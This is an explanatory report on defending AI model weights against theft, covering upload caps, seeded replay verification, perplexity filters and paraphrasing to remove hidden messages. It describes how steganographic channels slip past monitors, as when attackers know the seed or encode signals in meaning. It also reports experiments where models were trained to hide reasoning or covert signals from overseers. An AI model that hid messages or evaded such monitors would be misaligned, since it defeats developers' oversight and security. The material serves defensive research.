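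A customer's question passes through the outer data centre to the inner one, where the strong model writes an answer. The inner data centre runs the weak model over the answer and sends out only the information needed to correct the weak model's token predictions. The outer data centre runs the same weak model, applies the corrections and recovers the exact answer.

This method is called arithmetic coding. If the weak model gave a token probability p, encoding the token takes about log₂(1/p) bits. That is one bit at a probability of 50 per cent, about a seventieth of a bit at 99 per cent, and about ten bits at 0.1 per cent. Developers can reduce the number of bits by training the weak model to imitate the strong one. They can also train the strong model to write short answers that the weak model can predict, though this may make the answers slightly worse.

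At very high compression, protocol overhead becomes significant. At a tenth of a bit per token, a message carrying ten tokens for each of 128 customers holds only 128 bits, and ordinary internet protocols add more than that in addresses and other overhead. Greenblatt therefore assumed that the company would write its own protocol.

Roger ran a first test with small open models and got below one bit per token. Results improved with larger models, but reaching a tenth of a bit per token seemed unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to be predictable.

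Rinberg and colleagues tested compression on two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Using a small open model, Mistral-7B, as the shared predictor, they reduced the text to 0.18 of its original size. Adding adapters trained on particular subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, reduced this to 0.09. A working system has to choose the adapter from the customer's question, before the answer is available, and with that restriction they reached 0.10.

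They also tried lossy compression, in which the customer receives a useful answer but not the original wording. They asked the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the correct result, and then compressed the rewritten version. On competition mathematics and programming problems, this brought the text down to about 0.03 of its original size. (An experimental protocol that limits the strong model to ten yes-or-no answers goes much further, but it often fails.)

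The table shows how long a thief would need to copy the weights out if the developer lowered the upload cap in proportion to the compression and the thief could use the whole cap. It covers a 1 TB model whose customers receive 1 TB of uncompressed text a day, and a 100 MB adapter whose users receive 1 GB a day.

| Compression | Compressed size as a share of the original | Time to take 1 TB of weights | Time to take a 100 MB adapter |
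|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Shared model | 0.18 | 5.6 days | 13 hours |
| Shared model with subject adapters | 0.09 | 11 days | 27 hours |
| Brief rewriting, then compression | 0.03 | 33 days | 3.3 days |

For the weights, Rinberg and colleagues give 5, 10 and 20 days for the three kinds of compression. The 20-day figure is lower than a compression ratio of 0.03 would give, because they assume that rewriting doubles a tenfold gain to twentyfold, while a ratio of 0.03 is a gain of about 33-fold. The lower figure is safer for planning because mathematics and programming problems may not be typical of what customers ask.

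A model's weights might stay valuable for two years, so even a 33-day delay protects them only if somebody notices the theft and stops it. Anthropic and METR took two to three weeks to notice the misuse of API keys, and if a theft of weights went unnoticed for as long, an 11-day delay would be too short. Copying a terabyte at full speed should be easier to spot than misuse of keys, but a developer would have to show this in drills.

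The adapter figures apply to an organisation that runs a public model on its own machines and keeps only its adapter secret. Rinberg and colleagues based the figure of 1 GB a day on the usage of about 20 people working on AI safety, who together sent out around 5 GB a week. A cap of 1 GB a day would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model by 1,000 days, but the theft of the adapter by only 2.4 hours. To protect the adapter for a year, the cap would have to be 3,650 times lower, a far larger reduction than any of these methods allows. The organisation would do better to keep the adapter off machines that an intruder is likely to reach.

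### Sending less in the first place

Developers can also keep some of the output inside the data center. Models often write long passages of reasoning that customers never see, and a system may generate several answers and keep only the best. The hidden reasoning and rejected answers don't have to leave. Greenblatt suggested having a company's own researchers, who can be very heavy users, work on machines close to the model, with a separate cap on what leaves those machines.

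Keeping a model's reasoning inside the data center makes oversight harder, because staff outside can't inspect it. Greenblatt recommended storing all of the reasoning there, having another AI model monitor it, and sending out only what the monitor flags for review.

### Upload limits in practice

The upload limits Anthropic announced in May 2025 were among more than 100 new security controls. Many of the others followed established practice, but Anthropic considered the upload limits "a more unique, experimental control". To set them, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems. This had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, a benefit that does not depend on the upload rate allowed. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation in case it might have to keep model weights on air-gapped networks.

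Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists upload limits first among ten notable controls and describes them as making the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". This claim is modest, since even a limit that lengthened a theft from one hour to two would make it more time-consuming. The public description doesn't include the rate, an estimate of how long a theft would take or the detection time, so outsiders can't apply the protection-time rule. Anthropic has a reason to keep the rate secret, since a thief could use it to stay below the alarm threshold. But it could let an independent auditor check the figures and publish the conclusion.

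Anthropic again listed upload limits among ten controls in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so the public can't tell whether the upload limits have known weaknesses. State attackers with new methods and sophisticated insiders were still out of scope, and Anthropic said no leading AI developer could yet stop them. thezvi objects that this is no longer good enough, given how much harm could result if Anthropic's newest models were stolen.

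The most demanding published requirements come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI companies. SL5, or Security Level 5, is protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave must be in a single building, with a physical limit on the data that can leave it.

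Anthropic describes its own limits as network-level restrictions. If software enforces such a restriction, an intruder who takes over that software may be able to lift it. The SL5 Task Force wants hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software inside the enclave. *Prevent Exfiltration*, the part of the standard that covers these caps, leaves the rate to each developer but suggests ways to stay under it. One is to remove the model's reasoning from its answers. Another is to have the strong model send out only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models outside the enclave carry out.

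The physical cap would burden developers who train one model across several sites, because those sites have to exchange very large amounts of data. Under the SL5 standard, any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks. The task force concedes that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. It speculates that the sites could instead exchange their updates by disk once a day.

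### Growing traffic and smaller files

An upload cap delays theft of the weights for less time as customers use the model more, because the developer has to raise the cap while the weights stay the same size. If a company's traffic doubled every two months, as Google's did in mid-2025, and the cap rose with it, a delay of ten days in January would shrink to less than four hours by the next January. Compression can offset some of this growth, but the gain is one-time. An elevenfold reduction would offset about seven months of growth at that pace.

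Greenblatt's economic argument is a partial answer, since a company with that much demand has good reason to train a larger model. The SL5 Task Force has a better answer, which is that it expects the most sensitive models to create more value by doing AI research inside the company than by serving customers. A model used mainly for internal research could have a much lower upload cap than a popular chatbot.

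Thieves can also compress the weights. Shrinking the file to a quarter of its size would cut an 11-day upload to less than three days. They could even use the data centre to train a smaller imitation of the model, but this would occupy many chips for a long time. Greenblatt thought it would be very hard to hide, and not clearly easier than training a model elsewhere.

He also suggested that developers could make slow copying harder by regularly rearranging the numbers in the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Pieces copied at different times then don't fit together, so a thief who can't undo each rearrangement needs substantially more bandwidth.

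### Peaks and spare capacity

Traffic varies over the day, and a cap set at the average would delay answers at busy times. Suppose customers receive 1 TB a day on average but three times that rate in the busiest hour. A cable that can handle the peak can carry 3 TB a day, which leaves 2 TB a day unused. A thief could use that spare capacity to take a 1 TB model in about 12 hours without delaying any answers.

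In the discussion under the post by Rinberg and colleagues, a reader argued that this spare capacity matters more than the total. A thief who used all the bandwidth would block every customer, and somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The respondent agreed that developers need to leave some room, but suggested a limiter that allows short bursts while enforcing a fixed total over a longer period, such as a day. In the example, a daily total of 1.2 TB would leave a thief only 0.2 TB a day if customers' traffic stayed the same, so stealing the weights would take five days.

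A limiter that counts data over a day is slightly harder to trust than a cable whose width limits the rate, because the limiter needs software and the cable doesn't. The program would be under 200 lines, according to the reply. A developer could use both, with the cable as a backup in case the limiter fails.

A thief can also exceed the spare capacity by replacing customers' traffic. Greenblatt thought it would be hard to generate large amounts of fake traffic for long without anyone noticing. The thief could instead hide pieces of the weights in real answers, but this carries far less data because customers would notice strange or poor answers. If a thief can use only a tenth of the traffic, the times in the table become ten times as long. Whether a tenth is realistic depends on how well the developer can check outputs for hidden data.

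### Other exits

Staff, disks and radio signals can all carry data out without going through the capped cable. Greenblatt therefore designed a building to block these routes. It would have thick concrete walls, shielding against radio signals and a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables. Equipment could enter but never leave. Guards would search and scan people on their way out, and staff would work in groups of five so they could watch one another.

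Several independent devices would measure the traffic on the outgoing cable, and some would be made by different manufacturing processes in case an attacker had tampered with one type of hardware. Incoming data could travel over cables that physically carry signals in only one direction, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes similar one-way links. The developer would also have to limit how much information the timing of messages could carry.

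Greenblatt acknowledged that a determined attacker might still drill through a wall or smuggle out a storage device, but he considered forcing thieves to try this a large gain, because a physical attack requires people on site. This argument is persuasive when the thieves are criminals working from another country, but less so when a state can recruit an employee.

Most developers are far from having such a building. They rent computing power from several companies, and every additional site has its own cables, staff and equipment. Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, partly because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies in quality. A strict upload cap at one site does little to prevent theft if another site stores the same weights with a looser cap.

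### Using the model in place

An intruder who controls the servers may not need to copy the weights, because they can run the model there without the company's safeguards and send out only the answers. A few pages of dangerous instructions take up a few kilobytes, so any upload limit that lets customers receive their answers would also let those instructions out.

Greenblatt considered this much less harmful than theft, though it could still cause huge problems. The main difference is that the company can end it, whereas a thief can run stolen weights indefinitely and pass them on to others. He guessed that developers could make it hard to use a model this way without eventually being caught. Detection could still take weeks, as it did with METR's stolen key.

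## Checking model outputs for hidden data

An upload cap has to leave room for customers' answers, so a thief who controls the servers could still hide pieces of the weights in them. The detector that Rinberg and colleagues designed limits this by checking that each answer is the one the model should have written. The method is called inference verification. (Inference means running a trained model to produce answers.)

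The defence works because an honestly generated answer can vary very little. A model picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a seed, a number that fixes every random draw in advance. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer. In *DiFR*, a companion paper about detecting faulty or altered AI services, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Where a token differed, there were usually only two or three possibilities.

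### From seed to alarm

The check has six steps:

1. A trusted system assigns a seed to each request and logs it with the prompt and the answer.
2. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the seed determines which one the server should pick.
3. An isolated verification server, with its own trusted copy of the model, takes a random selection of logged answers and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
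4. It gives each token in the real answer a likelihood score, which estimates how probable it is that an honest server would have picked that token with that seed.
5. It flags tokens that score below a threshold, which the developer sets by testing honest traffic.
6. If there are too many flags, the system raises an alarm and the security team investigates.

A verifier can typically check an answer three to ten times as fast as a model can write it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. It also needs to check only a sample of the answers. If one answer in a hundred carried hidden data, 460 randomly chosen answers would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that did.

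### Why honest answers vary

Computers round their results at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with the randomness switched off, produced 80 different answers.

Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.5, "blue" 0.3 and "green" 0.2. One common method lays these out along a line from 0 to 1 and uses the seed to pick a point on it. "Red" covers 0 to 0.5, so if the point is 0.4999, the server writes "red". Suppose the verifier's arithmetic comes out slightly differently and gives "red" only 0.4998, which puts the same point in "blue". The check has to accept "red" as well as "blue", because an honest server can produce this mismatch. It can reject "green",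 which starts at 0.8, because no plausible rounding error is that large.

This tolerance limits how much data an attacker can hide without risking a flag. An attacker can send nothing at a position where the check accepts only one token, and at most one bit where it accepts two. If 5 per cent of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, an answer can carry at most 0.05 bits per token on average, however the attacker encodes the data. A stricter threshold lowers this limit but flags more tokens that carry no hidden data.

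### What the theorems bound

Rinberg and colleagues describe the problem as a game. An attacker who controls the server receives a random string of bits, which stands in for the weights. The attacker must produce an answer from which an outside partner can recover the whole string, and loses if the check flags the answer. The check is secure if it rarely flags honest answers and the partner is hardly more likely to recover the string than someone guessing blindly.

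The first theorem covers a partner who also knows the seed. An answer goes undetected only if the check accepts it, so it can carry at most log₂(N) bits of hidden data, where N is the number of acceptable answers.

Two more theorems give tighter limits when the partner does not know the seed. Both require the randomness for each token to depend on the tokens before it, so that the server can't plan far ahead. One also requires the server to commit to each token before a trusted system releases the randomness for the next. The other assumes only that the server has time to try a limited number of alternatives.

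All three theorems limit how much can get out undetected, and they rest on several assumptions:

- The verification server runs the correct code, and nobody can steal the weights through it.
- The log contains every message that leaves, and nobody can alter it.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- Nobody can choose or bias the seeds.
- The attacker has no side channels, such as the timing of answers.

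The paper is inconsistent about seeds. Its threat model lets outside attackers set them, but an appendix rules this out and warns that the guarantees weaken sharply if an attacker can influence the randomness. Following the appendix's restriction is safer, so a developer relying on this check should not let customers choose their own seeds.

### Results on four models

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real chatbot prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted how many tokens the check would accept at each position, rather than simulating an attack. This count gives an upper limit on how much data any attack could send.

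About 0.1 per cent of honest tokens from the 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got the worst possible likelihood score, so the researchers added a second test. It uses how highly the model ranked the token before any randomness was added. A token with a low likelihood score counts as "suspicious" if it is near the top of the model's ranking and "dangerous" if it is not.

With both tests, less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity remained for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which slows a thief by a factor of at least 200. By their estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte of text a day would therefore take more than 200 days instead of about one. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse.

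The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate for this result as below 10⁻², or one in 100, but the body gives it as 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000. The body is almost certainly right, because the paper's charts show the rate in per cent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for monitoring data centres, also cites the rate as one in 10,000. The rate applies to each token, so about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false flag at one in 10,000, and more than 99 per cent would at one in 100.

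The factor of 200 compares the residual capacity with the most that a token could carry, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of roughly 152,000 tokens. An attacker could reach 17 bits only by sending gibberish, which a simple filter would catch. In Roger's compression test, a small model could encode a larger model's text in less than one bit per token, so normal-looking text can hide less than one bit per token. The check leaves half a per cent of 17 bits, or about 0.09 bits per token. Against an attacker who has to write normal-looking text, it therefore reduces the capacity by a factor of about 11 at most, rather than 200.

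A developer who uses both compression and verification can't multiply the two gains, because they partly overlap. Compression lowers the upload cap by removing the predictable part of the text, and an attacker who wants to look normal couldn't have hidden data in that part anyway.

The delay also depends on how much text the model writes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* considers a data centre with 200,000 AI chips, all producing text at full speed under an attacker's control. With a residual capacity of about 0.1 bits per token, the data centre could still leak a terabyte in under three days. This is a worst case, at about 70 TB of text a day, but even 10 TB a day would cut the delay from 200 days to 20.

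Two other conditions could raise the residual capacity. The test prompts came from ordinary users, but an attacker could look for prompts that leave the model more choice. Rinberg and colleagues say it is an open question how much this would help. They also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Some versions accept more than one possible token, which could give an attacker more room to hide data.

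### When to raise the alarm

At one false flag per 10,000 tokens, a developer can't treat every flag as an attack. Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how many flags should trigger an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposed a rule that combines evidence from many answers.

The method first measures how often a trusted server's answers contain mismatches of various sizes. The monitor then keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when mismatches are more common than they should be, and triggers an alarm at 200. For honest traffic, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair or unfavourable games, and so has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars. After allowing for errors in the initial measurements, the chance of a false alarm is at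 most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs.

The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were during the initial measurements. The server must also be uncompromised during those measurements, or the monitor will treat an attacker's changes as normal.

The table shows the results for two simulated attacks, one by an attacker who does not know the seed and one by an attacker who does. Each run consisted of 250 answers.

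| Model | Honest tokens that differ on replay | Median answers before alarm, attacker without seed | Highest rate tested with seed, bits per token | Runs detected at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every attack without the seed and raised no false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that raises the alarm at the first "dangerous" token. This rule raised the alarm in at least 98 per cent of honest runs but never during the attack without the seed, because the classifier labelled that attack's mismatches only "suspicious". On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attack carried an estimated 0.12 bits per token, more than the 0.09 that Rinberg and colleagues' result allows. The 0.5 per cent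 figure therefore holds only if the developer also responds to an unusual number of suspicious tokens.

Attackers who know the seed are harder to catch, especially on the two models whose honest answers vary most. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, so a small rounding difference may change which part is used. Four models were too few to tell whether this design was the cause. At 0.030 bits per token, stealing a terabyte from a service that writes a terabyte a day would take about 17 months. The monitor might need more than 250 answers to detect such a leak, or might never detect it if the mismatches stay within the range it accepts as honest.

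### Filters for improbable text

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes a simpler check, in which a small language model reads everything that leaves the data centre and flags text with high perplexity, meaning text the model predicts badly. This requires neither seeds nor a copy of the protected model. The filter could tolerate many false alarms, because even if 100 megabytes of flagged text got out every day, stealing two terabytes that way would take 20,000 days.

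A commenter replied that a developer would do better to use the small model to compress the text. A filter checks only that text is predictable, so an attacker can still hide data in whatever the small model can't predict. With compression, a physical cap can limit that unpredictable part. Karvonen answered that a filter would still help if an attacker controlled only some of the machines, and that developers could use both. He had no measurements of how much a filter would reduce the capacity.

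Karvonen and colleagues later compared the two kinds of check on a different problem, detecting a model that a provider had altered to save memory. The check based on average improbability did little better than chance after they adjusted one setting to bring the average back to normal. The check based on the seed still worked, because only a few of the many probable answers to a prompt fit the seed.

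A filter is still useful against crude theft, such as sending the weights as long strings of numbers, and it takes little compute to run. It can't replace verification against an attacker who can produce normal-looking text.

### Removing the variation

A developer could also try to make replay exact. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* points out that many systems already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests are the same. In 2026, DeepSeek released software that keeps results identical even when the number of requests changes, reportedly with little loss of speed. If the server logs its full configuration, the verifier can repeat the calculation on identical hardware or on a simulation of it.

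Every mismatch would then be evidence of a fault or an attack. In a fully checked answer, an attacker could send nothing through the choice of tokens, which would eliminate that one channel. Karvonen and colleagues expect that many services will still need a statistical check, because those services use several types of chip and different software.

Even with exact replay, some data could still leak through the text. Answers sometimes break off because hardware fails, and an attacker who controls the hardware can fake such failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that this could leak about 1,000 bits a day from the 200,000-chip data centre it considers. That rate is negligible for model weights, but a 256-bit key could leak in about six hours.

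### What replay misses

Replay checks whether the server's output matches what a trusted copy of the model produces. It cannot detect a model that reveals its weights when running as intended, because the trusted copy would produce the same tokens. Developers have to prevent this through training and testing, or by inspecting the content of the answers.

The tests also cover only text, and Karvonen expected images and audio to be harder to check. Data can also leave through developers' accounts, logs and backups, which need their own limits. Encrypted backups are a particular concern because a thief who already has one needs only the key to read the weights.

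Verification also adds a second system to protect. The verification server holds a copy of the weights, and an intruder who takes it over can approve any answer. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having a separate team run it on isolated machines, with simple code that is easy to inspect. An upload cap suits this server much better than the server that handles customer requests, because the verification server only has to report whether each answer passed.

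Small secrets can still leak because they need little capacity. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. If the developer checks one answer in 100, there is an 84 per cent chance that none of the 17 is checked. Checking every answer before it is sent would help with larger leaks, but it would slow the service down, and a leak this slow might still look like ordinary variation.

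## Paraphrasing to remove hidden messages

Replay can't expose a message that the model itself has hidden in its answers. A defender who suspects the model, and not just the server, can have a second, trusted model reword each answer before anyone uses it. The second model keeps the meaning but chooses its own vocabulary, sentence structure and layout. This removes any message that depended on the original choices, even if nobody knew it was there.

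Paraphrasing matters most for a model's written reasoning, which developers read to check how the model reached an answer. If a model could hide steps of its reasoning in its wording, this check would be much less useful. Copies of a model could also use hidden messages to coordinate with one another.

### The active warden

Steganography is hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text, images or other data. Researchers often discuss it using a story Gustavus Simmons published in 1983. Two prisoners are planning an escape, and all their letters pass through a warden who will put them in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted, so they hide their plans in innocent-looking letters.

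*Steganography using the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP)* (2013) distinguishes passive wardens, who read everything but intervene only when something looks suspicious, from active wardens, who alter every message.

Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* describes how American postal censors in the Second World War moved the hands of watches, replaced loose stamps and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had destroyed whatever signal "dead" carried without having to work out what it meant.

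According to Anderson, an active warden can sometimes block a hidden channel completely. For example, a warden who understands the communication at least as well as the prisoners do can replace the hidden content with noise if it separates cleanly from the innocent content. In many other cases the two are bound together, and the warden can only add errors, which lowers the channel's rate. Paraphrasing can therefore eliminate a channel or only limit it, depending on how cleanly meaning separates from wording.

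Adding errors can still be effective. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) shows that the number of errors needed to break a hidden channel without a secret key grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. The cover is the innocent material that holds the message. With a cover 100 times as long, the warden needs at most about ten times as many errors. Spreading a message over a longer cover therefore makes it more fragile.

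The warden also has to leave the message usable. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* introduced the term "minimal requisite fidelity", which Los Alamos National Laboratory explains as a level of fidelity that users can accept but that destroys hidden messages. The paper concentrates on network protocols, where formal rules define what each part of a message means. Ordinary language has no such rules, so a paraphraser has to judge which differences between two sentences matter to the reader.

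### The 2023 measurements

Roger and Greenblatt first showed that hidden reasoning could help a model. They trained GPT-3.5 to hide an intermediate result in the wording of its answers. The model then gave opinions that matched the user's politics 80 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent when it answered without intermediate steps.

The test of paraphrasing used programs that answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. Most of the programs used GPT-4. The weaker GPT-3.5 reworded each answer, and a decoder that knew the hiding scheme tried to recover the string. GPT-4 also judged the quality of the answers before and after rewording. The questions were 256 general requests, many of them open-ended, and 254 mathematics problems.

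Paraphrasing almost always left fewer than 2 hidden bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. This result assumes that the paraphraser sees the question and keeps only what helps to answer it, and that a separate check penalises strange-looking answers.

Rewording barely affected the mathematics answers but reduced scores on the general requests by 8 per cent. The reworded mathematics answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, so the paraphraser was not simply solving the problems itself. However, the judge scored how good the working appeared, not whether the final answer was correct, so the mathematics scores are weak evidence that rewording preserves exact figures.

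Using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4 added about 5 per cent to the price of running the model. It added about 50 per cent to the time a user would wait, since GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

At 3 bits per kilobyte, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 85 kilobytes of text, or roughly 85 answers of the length GPT-4 wrote in the tests. Leaking a terabyte of model weights takes about 2,700 terabytes of text, which a service that writes a terabyte a day would need more than seven years to produce.

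These figures come from tests of particular schemes, so they are not an upper bound. Applying them to real models assumes that the researchers' schemes were at least as good as anything a model could devise. That was plausible in 2023, because the researchers' programs could perform long calculations and share a prearranged scheme, which models of the time could not easily do. The assumption is less plausible for much stronger models, which might exploit features of language that people don't notice. The tests also excluded schemes that targeted weaknesses in the paraphraser.

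Even when paraphrasing keeps the average leak small, some hidden messages can get through whole. One scheme that avoided looking suspicious used 30-bit messages and got an average of 2 bits per answer past the paraphraser. Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from how often the decoder recovered the whole message, and by their formula an average of 2 bits means that about one message in 12 arrived intact. For a defender protecting a short secret, that one message matters more than the average.

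Roger and Greenblatt give a formula for why such messages are hard to stop. Suppose an answer contains n hidden bits, and the decoder and the paraphraser each spot the message with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the decoder spots it and the paraphraser doesn't:

average bits that get through ≈ n × q × (1 − q)

With a 30-bit message and a q of 0.9, about 2.7 bits get through on average, even though the paraphraser catches nine messages in ten. The check for strange-looking answers is meant to discourage such long messages.

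### The steganographic gap

Counting bits requires knowing the message and the decoder, and a developer examining a real model knows neither. Comparing the model's text with normal text doesn't solve this, because normal reasoning varies between models and nobody has a sample known to be free of hidden content.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, proposed measuring what readers can do with the text instead. They compare a receiver, which may know how to read the hidden content, with a trusted monitor of similar ability that doesn't. Each attempts a task with and without the text, and the improvement in its score is its gain. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains:

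gap = receiver's gain − monitor's gain

The normalised gap is the gap divided by the receiver's gain. It is 0 when both readers gain equally and 1 when only the receiver gains.

Anwar and colleagues used this measure to train a paraphraser. They started with a model that had learned to use private code words while keeping track of a series of coin flips. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reword the first model's reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it if the receiver's answers got worse. For comparison, they trained another paraphraser with the penalty but not the reward.

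| Rewording | Receiver's gain, percentage points | Monitor's gain, percentage points | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 3.5 | 0.93 |
| Paraphraser trained only to preserve answers | 51.2 | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| Paraphraser also trained to reduce the gap | 51.1 | 48.0 | 0.06 |

The successful paraphraser translated the hidden content into language that the monitor could use but did not remove it, and the receiver gained as much as before. This helps a developer who wants to understand a model's reasoning, but it does not stop a leak, because an outside accomplice could read the translated text too. A defender trying to confine a secret needs the receiver's gain to fall.

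The experiment also tested paraphrasing under favourable conditions, with one simple task and a paraphraser trained on the model it had to decode. The ordinary paraphraser's failure may be the more useful finding, because a developer facing unknown code words would not have a paraphraser trained to decode them. Giving the monitor more time to reason narrowed the gap, because it worked out more of the code words.

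The measure depends on the choice of monitor and task. A monitor that is less capable than the receiver can produce a gap even when the text contains no hidden message. A developer will find no gap, even if there is a hidden message, if they test the wrong task, if the message affects behaviour only after the test, or if the receiver deliberately does badly.

### Messages carried by meaning

A paraphraser has to preserve a text's meaning, so it also preserves any message encoded in that meaning. If a question has eight equally good answers that differ in substance, the choice among them can carry up to three bits, and a faithful rewording will leave all three in place. A paraphraser that preserves meaning more accurately will also preserve such messages more reliably.

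Anwar and colleagues tested this with summaries of loan applications. They trained models to signal in a summary, without stating it, whether the applicant was English or Welsh. Two models put the signal in the layout, two in the wording and two in the meaning. Each model then read summaries and gave the loan decision, which in this artificial dataset depended entirely on nationality. Judging by the applicants' finances alone would have given the right decision about 70 per cent of the time.

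The researchers tried two sets of instructions for the paraphraser. The mild instructions, adapted from a prompt Anthropic had used, were to keep the structure and every detail. The aggressive ones were to change everything except the meaning.

| Where the signal was | Correct decisions, original text | After mild rewording | After aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, first test | 100% | 100% | 61% |
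| Layout, second test | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first test | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second test | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first test | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second test | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mild rewording reliably removed only one of the six signals, although all six were simple. Aggressive rewording was much better at removing signals in layout and wording but had almost no effect on signals in the meaning.

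Aggressive rewording also damaged the summaries. A model that compared them with the originals judged 16 per cent of them degraded, against 3 per cent for mild rewording. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, "12 years" became "a decade and a half". The errors tended to favour applicants, because vaguer language weakened the evidence against them. On summaries with no hidden signal, a separate model's accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67 to 59 per cent.

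These results also complicate using paraphrasing to test for hidden reasoning. Anwar and colleagues describe how Anthropic trained two copies of a base model, one on another model's original reasoning and one on a paraphrased version. If the copies perform equally well, the original reasoning may have contained no hidden content, or the paraphraser may have failed to remove it. If the copy trained on the paraphrased version does worse, the paraphrasing may have removed hidden content or legitimate details.

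Their own measure did better, showing a gap of at least 27 percentage points for all six signals. One gap was too large at first because the monitor was unfamiliar with the style of the summaries. When the monitor rewrote them in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent. The signals were artificial, however, and those that a model develops by itself might be less clear and easier to destroy.

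### Trusting the paraphraser

The security argument has to cover the paraphraser too, because a paraphraser that recognises a hidden message and cooperates with the sender can pass it on. Roger and Greenblatt therefore want one too weak to read the hidden message and preserve it. But a weak model may also misinterpret the text. If the best model a developer can trust is much less capable than the model whose output it paraphrases, paraphrasing may reduce quality much more than it did in the 2023 tests.

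Two steps in a program may work in either order, so their order could carry information. A paraphraser can safely swap them only if it understands the program well enough to know that nothing else depends on their order. In other cases, the paraphraser understands the text but can't produce an alternative. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a large prime number for use in cryptography, which a paraphraser may be unable to replace with another.

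One proposal is to penalise the original model for making unusual choices that are hard to reword. A developer could require standard examples, prime numbers from a common library and a strict coding style. These restrictions give the model fewer ways to hide a message before the paraphraser sees the text. They also work better than paraphrasing when every digit matters, but they make the model less flexible.

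The text may also contain instructions that take over the paraphraser. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that checks everything an AI agent sends out and can have a model rephrase it. A fixed prompt tells the model to treat the text as data and ignore any instructions in it, but Metere concedes that this does not guarantee protection against a capable attack.

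If the rephrasing model is unavailable, Metere's system sends the text without rephrasing it. That keeps the agent working, but a defender who relies on rephrasing for security should block the message instead. Otherwise, an attacker can get a hidden message through by making the rephrasing model fail.

### Fixed rules, images and sound

Metere did not measure how much information survives the model-based rephraser, because its output varies from run to run. He measured a simpler component that uses fixed rules to replace interchangeable words and grammatical forms with a single standard choice. In 40 trials of each of four hiding schemes, it reduced the measured leak to zero. The schemes used only the kinds of choice the rules covered, so the result shows that the rules work but provides little evidence about wording they don't cover.

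The system leaves this component in a monitoring mode by default, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. In that mode, it flagged every message with data hidden in its choice of synonyms but let the data through.

Agents can also send pictures and sound, which people can't reword, so the equivalent is to remove detail that a person wouldn't notice. For images, Metere's system rounds each colour value to one of 64 levels, which changes it by at most 2 units on a scale of 0 to 255. After rounding, two receivers that had recovered all the hidden data from the original images did no better than chance. A coarse enough signal would still survive, which Metere accepted because stronger rounding starts to damage the picture visibly.

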